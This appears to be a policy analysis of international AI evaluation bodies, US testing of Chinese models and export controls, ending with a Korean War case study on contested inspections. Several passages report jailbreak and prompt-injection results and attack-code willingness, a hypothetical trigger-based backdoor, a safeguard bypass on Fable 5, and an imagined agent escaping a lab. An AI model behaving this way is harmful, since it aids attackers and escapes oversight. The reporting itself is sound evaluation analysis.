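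Kenya, the network's only African member, checked answers in Kiswahili in the first 2025 exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the second, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice such errors therefore had little control over the automated judges, although Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of labour caused the errors.

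Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs, so poverty does not fully explain Kenya's position. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand of the work. Besides being fairer, this would help an evaluation body that might face a boycott, because an institute that has run a test itself can defend the result when a rival government attacks it, while one that only translated the questions has to trust its partners' results.

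The United States has participated unevenly. Vij and colleagues do not list it among those who conducted the multilingual test, but Adan and colleagues say it took part in that test and missed only the test of agents. They found no joint test published after July 2025.

### What the network's papers left open

The members turned instead to agreeing on methods. Their list of February 2026, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out, says that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, estimate the uncertainty in the results and consider different languages and cultures. It also names five unresolved questions:

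- whether an evaluation should rest on a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- what to publish and what to keep secret
- how flexible a standard report form should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers that three institutes had written on these questions before the network met in Seoul in July. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France wrote about setting priorities. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. A state outside the network would have no part in deciding those exceptions.

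The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first guide to good practice in July. The guide covers existing tests that a computer can grade. It advises evaluators to always score answers in the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out the most a model can do. Following this advice would help two laboratories explain why they got different results. But the guide leaves out how to interpret results, build new tests, attack a model's safeguards and measure a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, and it deals with agents only in part. A dispute between governments over a frontier model would probably concern these harder matters, above all what a score implies about danger.

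The guide is advice for evaluators, and nothing in it obliges one government to accept another's findings.

### What China's organisation is for

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). No G7 or EU country was among them (The Business Times, *Waico*). Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July (Qianlong, 2026).

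China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members. A spokesman quoted by Yicai (2026) said China would now work to get it running, focusing on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). WAICO therefore has a legal basis and many members, but it has hardly begun to work.

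The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru adds exchanging technology, coordinating national strategies, conducting joint research and teaching, and expanding the use of AI in industry and medicine.

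None of these accounts mentions testing models, inspecting developers or certifying results. Most founding members buy or borrow AI systems made elsewhere, so a promise of technology and training probably appeals to them more than an offer to inspect American or Chinese laboratories. The reference to safety would not by itself give WAICO a right to examine a model. Harmonising technical standards comes closer to evaluation, because a standard can specify how to measure what a model does. WAICO could perhaps begin evaluation work through standards without changing its agreement, though it has not published any tests.

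### Benchmarking through the telecommunications agency

China is doing its more concrete work on evaluation at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In March 2025 the ITU adopted Recommendation F.748.44, a voluntary standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other AI products. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the ITU presents the recommendation as the first international standard of its kind.

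Engineers are now turning the recommendation into a testing system, which its backers describe as global public infrastructure. At the ITU's AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, led the launch of an international initiative to develop the system jointly. Countries that cannot afford a full testing institute might be able to use shared tasks and tools.

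The ITU has an advantage over the network and WAICO because both the United States and China belong to it. Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of its standards bureau, argued at the summit that technical standards are the most practical way to begin cooperating on AI. Companies may also adopt standards that their governments do not require. Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards organisation, said that standards bring credibility and access to markets.

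The UN connection would not convince everyone that the results were neutral. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes a benchmark helps decide what counts as safe or capable, and Chinese institutions have put more effort into this forum than Western ones. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas the Chinese have planned and organised for it. An American official who distrusted the results could cite the academy's leading role, much as a Chinese official could cite NIST's words about authoritarian influence.

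### Do these bodies compete?

*Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, offers a way to judge whether such bodies are rivals. It describes what states do when an established international institution no longer suits them. Some move their efforts to another existing institution with more favourable rules (regime shifting). Others create a new one to challenge the old (competitive regime creation). Germany, for instance, thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewable energy, and led the founding of a separate agency for it in 2009.

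The concept applies only when an institution with settled rules and practices already exists in the field. A dissatisfied coalition of members or outsiders must also turn to an alternative whose rules conflict with the old ones or change them substantially.

WAICO fits this description only in part. The evaluation network existed first and China was outside it, but the network's main product is advice on testing, and none of WAICO's listed functions contradicts that advice. WAICO does not clearly challenge the UN either. Its agreement treats the UN as the central forum, and Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping announced in 2023. WAICO may in time draw attention and money away from the UN, because its headquarters are in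 Shanghai and China sponsors it, but so far this is a prediction.

The ITU initiative looks more like regime shifting. China has no seat in the network, and a Chinese institute is leading test development in an older organisation where Chinese experts are influential. But China's motive is uncertain. The ITU adopted its recommendation only four months after the network began, so drafting had probably started before the network existed, and China might have pursued the project without it.

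American policy fits the concept at least as well. The United States objected to the UN's work on AI and turned to groups whose members it could help choose. One of these is Pax Silica, an initiative that Trump promotes to protect supply chains for AI and computer chips from China. Some observers see WAICO as its competitor, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relays the South China Morning Post. The two may compete for governments' loyalty, but Pax Silica deals with access to chips and materials, so it is not an alternative source of test results.

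Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the contest over AI to that between the United States and the Soviet Union. The comparison fits the hostility between the two rival governments better than it fits the membership of WAICO and the network, which already share members and whose rules would allow them to share more. If governments end up in two closed camps, the cause is more likely to be political pressure than a conflict between the two groups' rules.

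### Pressure to choose, and offers to talk

*Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that American officials drafted a letter in August 2026 that would tell 35 partner countries to choose the American AI coalition over WAICO. The letter was still unsent on 17 August. Officials considered an ultimatum, but the draft does not show that the government adopted one. Even so, news of it could make a smaller country hesitate to share test results with the other side.

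China has taken the opposite approach in public. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily that China would welcome the United States into WAICO and that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. Beijing risked little by making the offer, since China would look like the more open of the two if the United States refused, and would bring its rival into an organisation that China founded and hosts if it accepted.

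The two governments also announced a direct dialogue on AI on 26 September, which The Business Times interprets as a pragmatic attempt to set guardrails for an escalating technology conflict. The dialogue could support a channel for reporting serious incidents, which would need much less agreement than an evaluation body. If an experimental agent escaped from a laboratory and attacked computers in the other country, one government could warn the other without either having to accept an inspector or a common test.

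A private channel between the United States and China would do little for other countries. The governments of Kenya or Indonesia, for example, would see warnings only if one of the two powers chose to pass them on, and neither power would have to publish the evidence. The channel would also deal mainly with incidents that had already happened, whereas an evaluator hopes to find dangers before a model is released. It could still help an evaluation body indirectly if the two powers got used to describing incidents in the same terms.

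### States in more than one group

Kenya is the clearest link between the groups. It signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call in September and is the only member of the evaluation network among WAICO's 29 original signatories, as listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Kenyan officials could explain the network's methods in Shanghai and propose fraud or language tests that both groups might use.

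They would have more trouble vouching for results. Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of computing power reserved for evaluation. If a Chinese official asked whether a score was right, Kenya could explain how its partners had obtained it but might be unable to rerun the test. It might also hesitate to share the network's confidential findings, especially if the United States had warned it to choose a side.

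Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement, and its president said at the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. But Kazakhstan has no seat in the network and took no part in the joint tests. It could host talks or recommend a common standard to other WAICO members, though it has no network results to share with them.

South Africa may be better placed than its absence from the network suggests. It signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian Call, and researchers at two of its universities have already built and run their own language benchmark, partly on university hardware. Singapore, by contrast, has a central role in the network's tests but no seat in WAICO.

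These countries could work together most easily on open-weight models. The multilingual test's prompts and software are public. A South African laboratory could download the same model, repeat Singapore's test and present its own results in Shanghai, without asking anyone there to trust the network.

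## National institutes testing foreign companies' models

The evaluation network did not disclose which model earned which score in its joint tests, but national institutes have been more open in their own reports. Since September 2025 the American institute has reported on named Chinese models. Most of the developers had already put the parameters online, so they had little say in whether their models were tested. Britain's institute mainly wants to test closed American models before release, but for a short period in autumn 2026 it could not because the White House had asked the companies to withhold them.

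### What the American institute found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, part of the US Commerce Department. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but it published most of its work on Chinese models under the older name. Donald Trump told the center in his AI Action Plan to study those models, including for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

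Its first report appeared on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the institute compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

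The differences in security were larger. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents running the leading American models. The network had also tested this form of hijacking. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5 per cent for V3.1 in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

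Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that American AI dominates, and described reliance on foreign AI as dangerous. The institute was more careful in its report. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that the institute called its results preliminary, acknowledged that its measurements had limitations, and said that including a model did not imply that it was superior to any other.

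Later CAISI reports were more favourable to Chinese developers. In December 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) judged in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Beijing company's model roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. But it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved writing attack code, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

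Later that month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Lutnick again presented the result as evidence of American leadership.

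The newest Chinese model the institute has covered is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

### Who chose the tests

DeepSeek and CAISI matched V4 Pro to models released about half a year apart. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time, whereas CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both may have reported their results accurately, since they used different tests.

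To combine its test results, CAISI uses a method from educational measurement that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where the function σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

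The single number combines very uneven results. On the science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro was never more than six percentage points behind GPT-5.5. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on three others: a set of hacking puzzles, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, but scored about 200 points lower on the combined scale. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and an institute that gave mathematics more weight would probably have reported a smaller gap.

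CAISI developed both the hacking benchmark and PortBench, and it keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train their models to pass it. A Chinese engineer could still object that a rival government wrote the test and lets nobody else read it. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on their results. This rules out dropping the tests on which DeepSeek did well, but a set of tests can favour American models from the start. The abstract puzzles are better evidence for CAISI because an outside foundation wrote them and V4 Pro still fell well short.

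The political test is harder to defend as neutral. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* explains that CAISI wrote its own test because no standard one existed. CAISI put the same questions to American and Chinese models, but scored them only for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. A test of government propaganda in general would also have looked for American government propaganda. Still, a neutral tester would want to know that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and only 7 per cent in English.

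The 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such test. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained about this to Lutnick in August. Khanna (2026) also asked why the government had, according to press reports, blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. The institute lost one director in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. Even if such an evaluator reports honestly on every model it tests, it may have little control over which reports the public sees.

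### Which models it compared

In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. The claim rested on one American model, GPT-5-mini, which cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. When CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, it explained its choice of comparison more fully. It excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI published this result although it contradicted the previous year's announcement, which suggests that its staff were not simply producing the results their minister wanted.

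Tom's Hardware noted that the 2025 report left out DeepSeek's V3.2. The model was probably too new to test in time. This kind of unfairness is hard to avoid in a fast-moving field, and it can affect either side.

CAISI's choice of which versions to test raises a more serious problem. Companies that run closed models put extra safeguards around them, such as filters that block dangerous requests. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off those outer safeguards on the leading American models, so it tested versions the public cannot get. For the security tests, it used Anthropic and OpenAI models with the safeguards on. In both sets of tests, it ran GLM-5.2 without added safeguards, as someone who had downloaded it would.

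Each choice is reasonable, because a government worried about attacks wants to know the most a model can do, and a customer wants to know how well the product resists misuse. But together they mean that the report measures American models' ability without restrictions and their safety with protections in place, a combination no ordinary customer can buy. CAISI acknowledges that testing Z.ai's own online service might have given different results, especially on security.

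### How accurate the scores are

Measurement errors are easier to settle. CAISI checked its installation of GLM-5.2 by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published. It used instructions written by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the model's scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without them. A careless tester could have left out those instructions and reported the lower scores in good faith.

The results were still somewhat uncertain. CAISI's report of 8 July scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on a benchmark for writing attack code, while the joint report of 23 July scored it at 24 per cent on the same benchmark without explaining the change. The difference is about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 in the later report, so it does not reverse their ranking, but it would matter when comparing models with closer scores.

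Other institutes can check such figures. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and placed it near Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, much as CAISI had. Japan's AI safety institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Britain and Japan are American allies, so Beijing might find their results less convincing than a replication by a Brazilian or South African laboratory.

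### What Beijing and Congress object to

Neither the Chinese government nor DeepSeek appears to have replied publicly to CAISI's findings. Beijing did respond when the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies on 19 October 2026. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and politicising technology (The Straits Times, *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies*). The commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory (Global Times, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

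These statements are about American motives, so repeating a benchmark would not answer them. The ban was based largely on the fear that DeepSeek would send American data to servers in China. That risk is much smaller when an agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers, yet the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that better scores would not have prevented the ban.

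The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also reported on 20 November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss. This could well be true, since a developer might train a model to misbehave only when it meets a rare trigger. But if a government considers that possibility enough to exclude a model, a good result from even a neutral evaluator will not change its mind.

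### Britain loses early access

The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 together in July. But Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which draws on the Telegraph and Politico, reports that in late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers to stop giving their new models to the British institute, AISI. The administration's reason was that the United States should check the models first because the developers were American. The companies did not object.

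The exact date of the original US request is uncertain. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, doesn't give one and relies on the Telegraph for the reversal of 11 October. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would again be able to test models before release.

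Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Bloomberg's account, in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, adds that Anthropic gave AISI no reason for withholding the latest Mythos. No other affected model has been publicly named, but other tests may have been delayed or cancelled without the public knowing.

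Bloomberg describes the American policy as a rule that companies should wait until US authorities had judged a model secure before giving the British access. The British could still test the model second, but a company that released it two days after American approval would leave AISI only those two days to find a fault and get it fixed.

Britain was badly placed to resist. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests the leading models, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted the country to act as an "honest broker" between the powers. But neither AISI's expertise nor Britain's close relations with Washington gave Britain a right to the models. It regained access because Narayan lobbied for it. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

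### The export controls of June 2026

Washington had used a much stronger instrument on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

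*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to an Amazon researcher who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, who feared that criminals could use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) warns that the government did not publish its letter, so outsiders know its reasons mostly from second-hand accounts.

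The government based the order on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had not previously treated access to a model as an export. It let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

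None of these accounts says that AISI lost a test because of the June order. But its British staff were foreign persons, so the licence rule would have covered them unless the US government exempted them. An international body could not escape such a rule by opening a laboratory in California, because its Kenyan and Finnish evaluators would still be foreign persons there. It would need an exemption in advance, which the government could probably withdraw later.

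### What open weights change

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran it on servers under its own control. It did not need the agreement of Z.ai or the Chinese government, so it could have run the same test even if Beijing had boycotted CAISI. During the autumn block, Britain could likewise still test any Chinese model whose parameters were online.

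Kimi K3 was a partial exception. CAISI and AISI published their assessment four days before Moonshot was due to release the parameters, and they ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They did not say whether Moonshot had cooperated. Until a developer publishes a model's parameters, evaluators can use it only on terms set by whoever hosts it.

An evaluator that waits until the developer publishes a model's parameters loses the main benefit of pre-release access, because the developer can no longer recall the copies people have downloaded. The evaluator can still warn the public. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, so a good result on refusing dangerous requests applies only to the version the evaluator tested.

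An evaluator may be able to get a fault in a closed model fixed before release, but only if the developer agrees and its government does not object. The evaluator also needs access to closed models to measure how far open models lag behind them. Anyone with enough computing power can check CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on the public benchmarks, but a Chinese laboratory could not check the accompanying scores for American models in the same way, because CAISI tested versions of those models without the outer safeguards.

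An international body that relied on open weights could therefore survive a Chinese boycott more easily than an American boycott, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. They could stop at any time, and Beijing would then have the same power over foreign evaluators that Washington used in September.

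## The Korean War: a Red Cross inquiry refused and a commission divided between blocs

During the Korean War of 1950–53, China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading disease from aircraft. They refused to let the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) examine the evidence, saying it was not neutral. When the fighting ended, the two sides created an inspection body and each chose half of its members, but it stopped inspecting within three years.

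### What the Red Cross could offer

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private organisation in Geneva that has helped the victims of war since 1863. Its main tasks come from the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on protecting people in wartime that states revised in 1949. The Third Convention allows it to offer prisoners of war its services, including visits, relief and inspections of their conditions. The committee cannot force a government to let it into a camp, so in practice it needs the consent of whoever runs the camp.

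Red Cross delegates normally report what they find in confidence to the governments concerned. This gives camp commanders less reason to turn them away than if the delegates published their findings. But outsiders often cannot tell what the delegates saw or whether anyone acted on it.

Only Swiss citizens sit on the ICRC's governing committee. When the ICRC offered its help to both Korean governments on 26 June 1950, the day after the North invaded the South, its telegrams described a "neutral and non-political institution composed exclusively Swiss citizens". The rule prevents disputes between states over seats, and no member comes from a country at war as long as Switzerland stays out of the war. But a government that regards Switzerland as aligned with its enemy cannot add a member of its own to balance the committee.

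North Korea saw the committee as "western" and "capitalist" and never let it in. It told the UN Secretary-General that its forces were following the Third Convention, but it did not answer the committee's telegrams. The committee's president, Paul Ruegger, travelled to China in March 1951 with a plane carrying more than a ton of medicines for the North. The plane got no further than Hong Kong because authorisation to continue never came.

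The delegates therefore worked only in the South, visiting prisoners held by the UN Command, the American-led force fighting for South Korea. Even there, the Command accepted the committee's role only for prisoners of war and for several years kept it from bringing relief to civilians. The committee could inspect the camps of the side it supposedly favoured, including Koje-do, where deadly violence broke out in 1952, but not North Korea's.

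### The accusation and the request for an inquiry

North Korea first accused the United States of germ warfare in May 1951, alleging that American forces had spread smallpox. The larger campaign began on 22 February 1952, when North Korea's foreign minister, Bak Hun Yung, said that American aircraft had dropped insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, endorsed the charge two days later, and on 8 March he said that 448 American aircraft had carried germ-bearing insects into north-east China on at least 68 occasions in less than a week (Leitenberg 2019, *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War*).

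Many Chinese had reason to find the allegation of American germ warfare believable. Japan had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had afterwards protected the Japanese officers who developed them. The United States had also never ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of such weapons, as Soviet diplomats often pointed out.

The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, denied the charge of bacteriological warfare on 4 March and asked the accusers to admit the Red Cross. A week later he asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. Within a day it wrote to China and North Korea, offering to do so if both sides agreed. The committee usually relied on Swiss nationals, but for this inquiry it proposed a team of three Swiss, two Indians and a Pakistani. It repeated the offer twice in March. On 10 April it said it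 would treat silence after the 20th as a refusal, and at the end of the month it gave up. Hansard's *Bacteriological Warfare Allegation* records a British minister confirming in July that nothing had changed.

China gave its reasons to other audiences. Its state news agency called the committee a "lackey of American imperialism". The International Scientific Commission (1952), which China later invited to investigate instead, gives a calmer account. On 29 March Kuo Mo-Jo, who led China's official peace committee, spoke in Oslo to the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation. He said that the two governments did not think the Red Cross was free enough from political influence to hold an unbiased inquiry. The two governments later also objected to the World Health Organization (WHO), which had offered help against epidemics, because it belonged to the UN. China also claimed that either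 body's real aim would be to gather intelligence on how well the germ weapons worked.

The objection to the WHO had some force, because the UN's own Command was fighting China and North Korea, and the government in Taiwan still held China's UN seat. The case against the Red Cross was weaker. Half of the proposed team came from India and Pakistan, and the accusers never asked for different members. The concern about espionage applied to any foreign scientist, including those China later invited, because anyone who learned how many people had died could have passed the figure to Washington.

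Moscow had meanwhile found legal grounds for North Korea to refuse the Red Cross. The historian Weathersby, in *Deceiving the Deceivers*, describes how the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked his staff in March how North Korea might do this, before North Korea had asked for advice. His officials replied that under the Geneva Convention the warring parties would investigate alleged violations, so Pyongyang could decline. Whatever Gromyko's motives, the gap in the committee's mandate was real, because the treaties gave it the right to visit prisoners but not to investigate an accusation about weapons.

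### The vetoes at the UN

The dispute reached the Security Council in June 1952. The State Department's *Editorial Note* says that the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, proposed on the 18th that all states join the Geneva Protocol. Two days later the United States replied with a draft resolution asking the Red Cross to investigate the charges and report to the Council. A public report to a political body would have departed from the confidentiality that usually helped the committee gain access. The Council refused a Soviet request to invite China and North Korea, so the accused government took part in the debate without its two accusers. Ten of the eleven members voted for the American draft, but the Soviet Union vetoed it on 3 July.

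The United States then asked the Council to conclude from the refusal that the charges "must be presumed to be without substance and false". On 9 July, nine members voted in favour and one abstained, but the Soviet Union cast its second veto on the matter.

The American inference was partly reasonable. Governments that refuse inspectors are usually the accused, but here the accusers refused, although they controlled the ground, the insects and the witnesses and stood to gain most if an outsider confirmed their story. Still, a government that is telling the truth may refuse an honest inspector because it distrusts him. The refusal made the charge less credible but did not disprove it, and the American draft would have had the Council treat the refusal as disproof.

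In April 1953 the General Assembly voted 51 to 5, with 4 abstentions, to approve a commission of investigation with a different composition. It proposed members from Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, Sweden and Uruguay, and none from Switzerland or either superpower. All five countries were willing to serve, but China and North Korea would not cooperate, and the Assembly's president reported in July that the commission could not do its work.

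### The scientists China invited

China preferred to choose its own investigators. Kuo told the Oslo meeting that the two governments would welcome "impartial and independent scientists", and the World Peace Council agreed to form a commission. A Chinese physicist, Tsien San-Tsiang, stayed in Europe to recruit members and sent the invitations in Kuo's name. The report mentions with regret that some distinguished scientists could not come.

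The six members came from Brazil, Britain, France, Italy, the Soviet Union and Sweden. Joseph Needham, the best known, was a Cambridge biochemist who had worked for the British government in wartime China. He had at first doubted that Japan was spreading plague there with infected fleas, but concluded in 1944 that it was. The Soviet member, N. N. Zhukov-Verezhnikov, had been the chief medical expert at a Soviet trial of Japanese servicemen for germ warfare. The members took turns as chair, and Tsien joined the discussions but had no vote.

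The commission was more varied in nationality than the Red Cross had ever been. Five of its six members came from countries outside the communist bloc, including Britain and France, which had troops fighting on the UN side in Korea. But one side of the dispute had picked all six, through an organisation that supported its cause, so a list of their nationalities would have made the group look more balanced than it was.

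The commission worked in China and North Korea from late June to the end of August 1952. Its members relied on the two countries' health ministries for most of their material. They also spent days in laboratories, questioned hundreds of witnesses and met four captured American airmen. In mid-July they visited the Kan-Nan district, where villagers said plague-infected voles had appeared after an aircraft passed. They held meetings in Pyongyang for only four days.

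The investigators did not accept everything they heard. They found that a supposed tick in an earlier report had been a mite, and that Korean officials could no longer connect certain bat flies with an attack. They also could not link an outbreak of encephalitis to American flights. But they did not doubt that American forces had used germ weapons. Their report, which the Soviet Union circulated at the UN as the Security Council's *Note Dated 1 October 1952* (1952), concludes that the Americans used many different methods, some apparently developed from Japan's. It withholds the number of deaths on the ground that the figure would be useful to the attackers.

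The commission's main weakness was that it did not control the evidence. A bacteriologist can establish that a culture contains plague, but showing that an American aircraft delivered it requires tracing the culture to a vole, the vole to a field and the field to a flight. Chinese and Korean officials supplied almost all the evidence for those steps, and the commission wrote that it had no reason to doubt their competence or honesty. Asked what proof he had that the plague samples really came from the unusual swarm of voles, Needham reportedly answered, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists." Chemical weapons inspectors have since faced the same difficulty with samples that other people collected.

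The commission's members went to Kan-Nan and questioned people there, so Leitenberg is slightly too harsh in writing that it did no field investigation at all. But they went as guests, with officials from the Chinese reception committee, and interviewing witnesses whom the hosts have produced is a poor substitute for collecting one's own samples.

Western governments concentrated on discrediting the commission's members. *The Courage of Galileo* (Buchanan, 2001) describes how the scientists came home to find themselves portrayed as dupes. In September 1952 the State Department decided to show that the commission was not impartial and to look for ways of "shooting holes" in its science. Some scientists did examine the evidence. Three Canadians, whose assessment their country's delegate presented at the UN, attributed the strange insects to an enormous and probably unprecedented collecting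 effort. A government that sends whole villages out to search the snow will find things nobody had noticed before. Australian and New Zealand scientists also rejected the claims. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's wartime scientific adviser, told him privately that the evidence was nonsense but did not suggest publishing a rebuttal.

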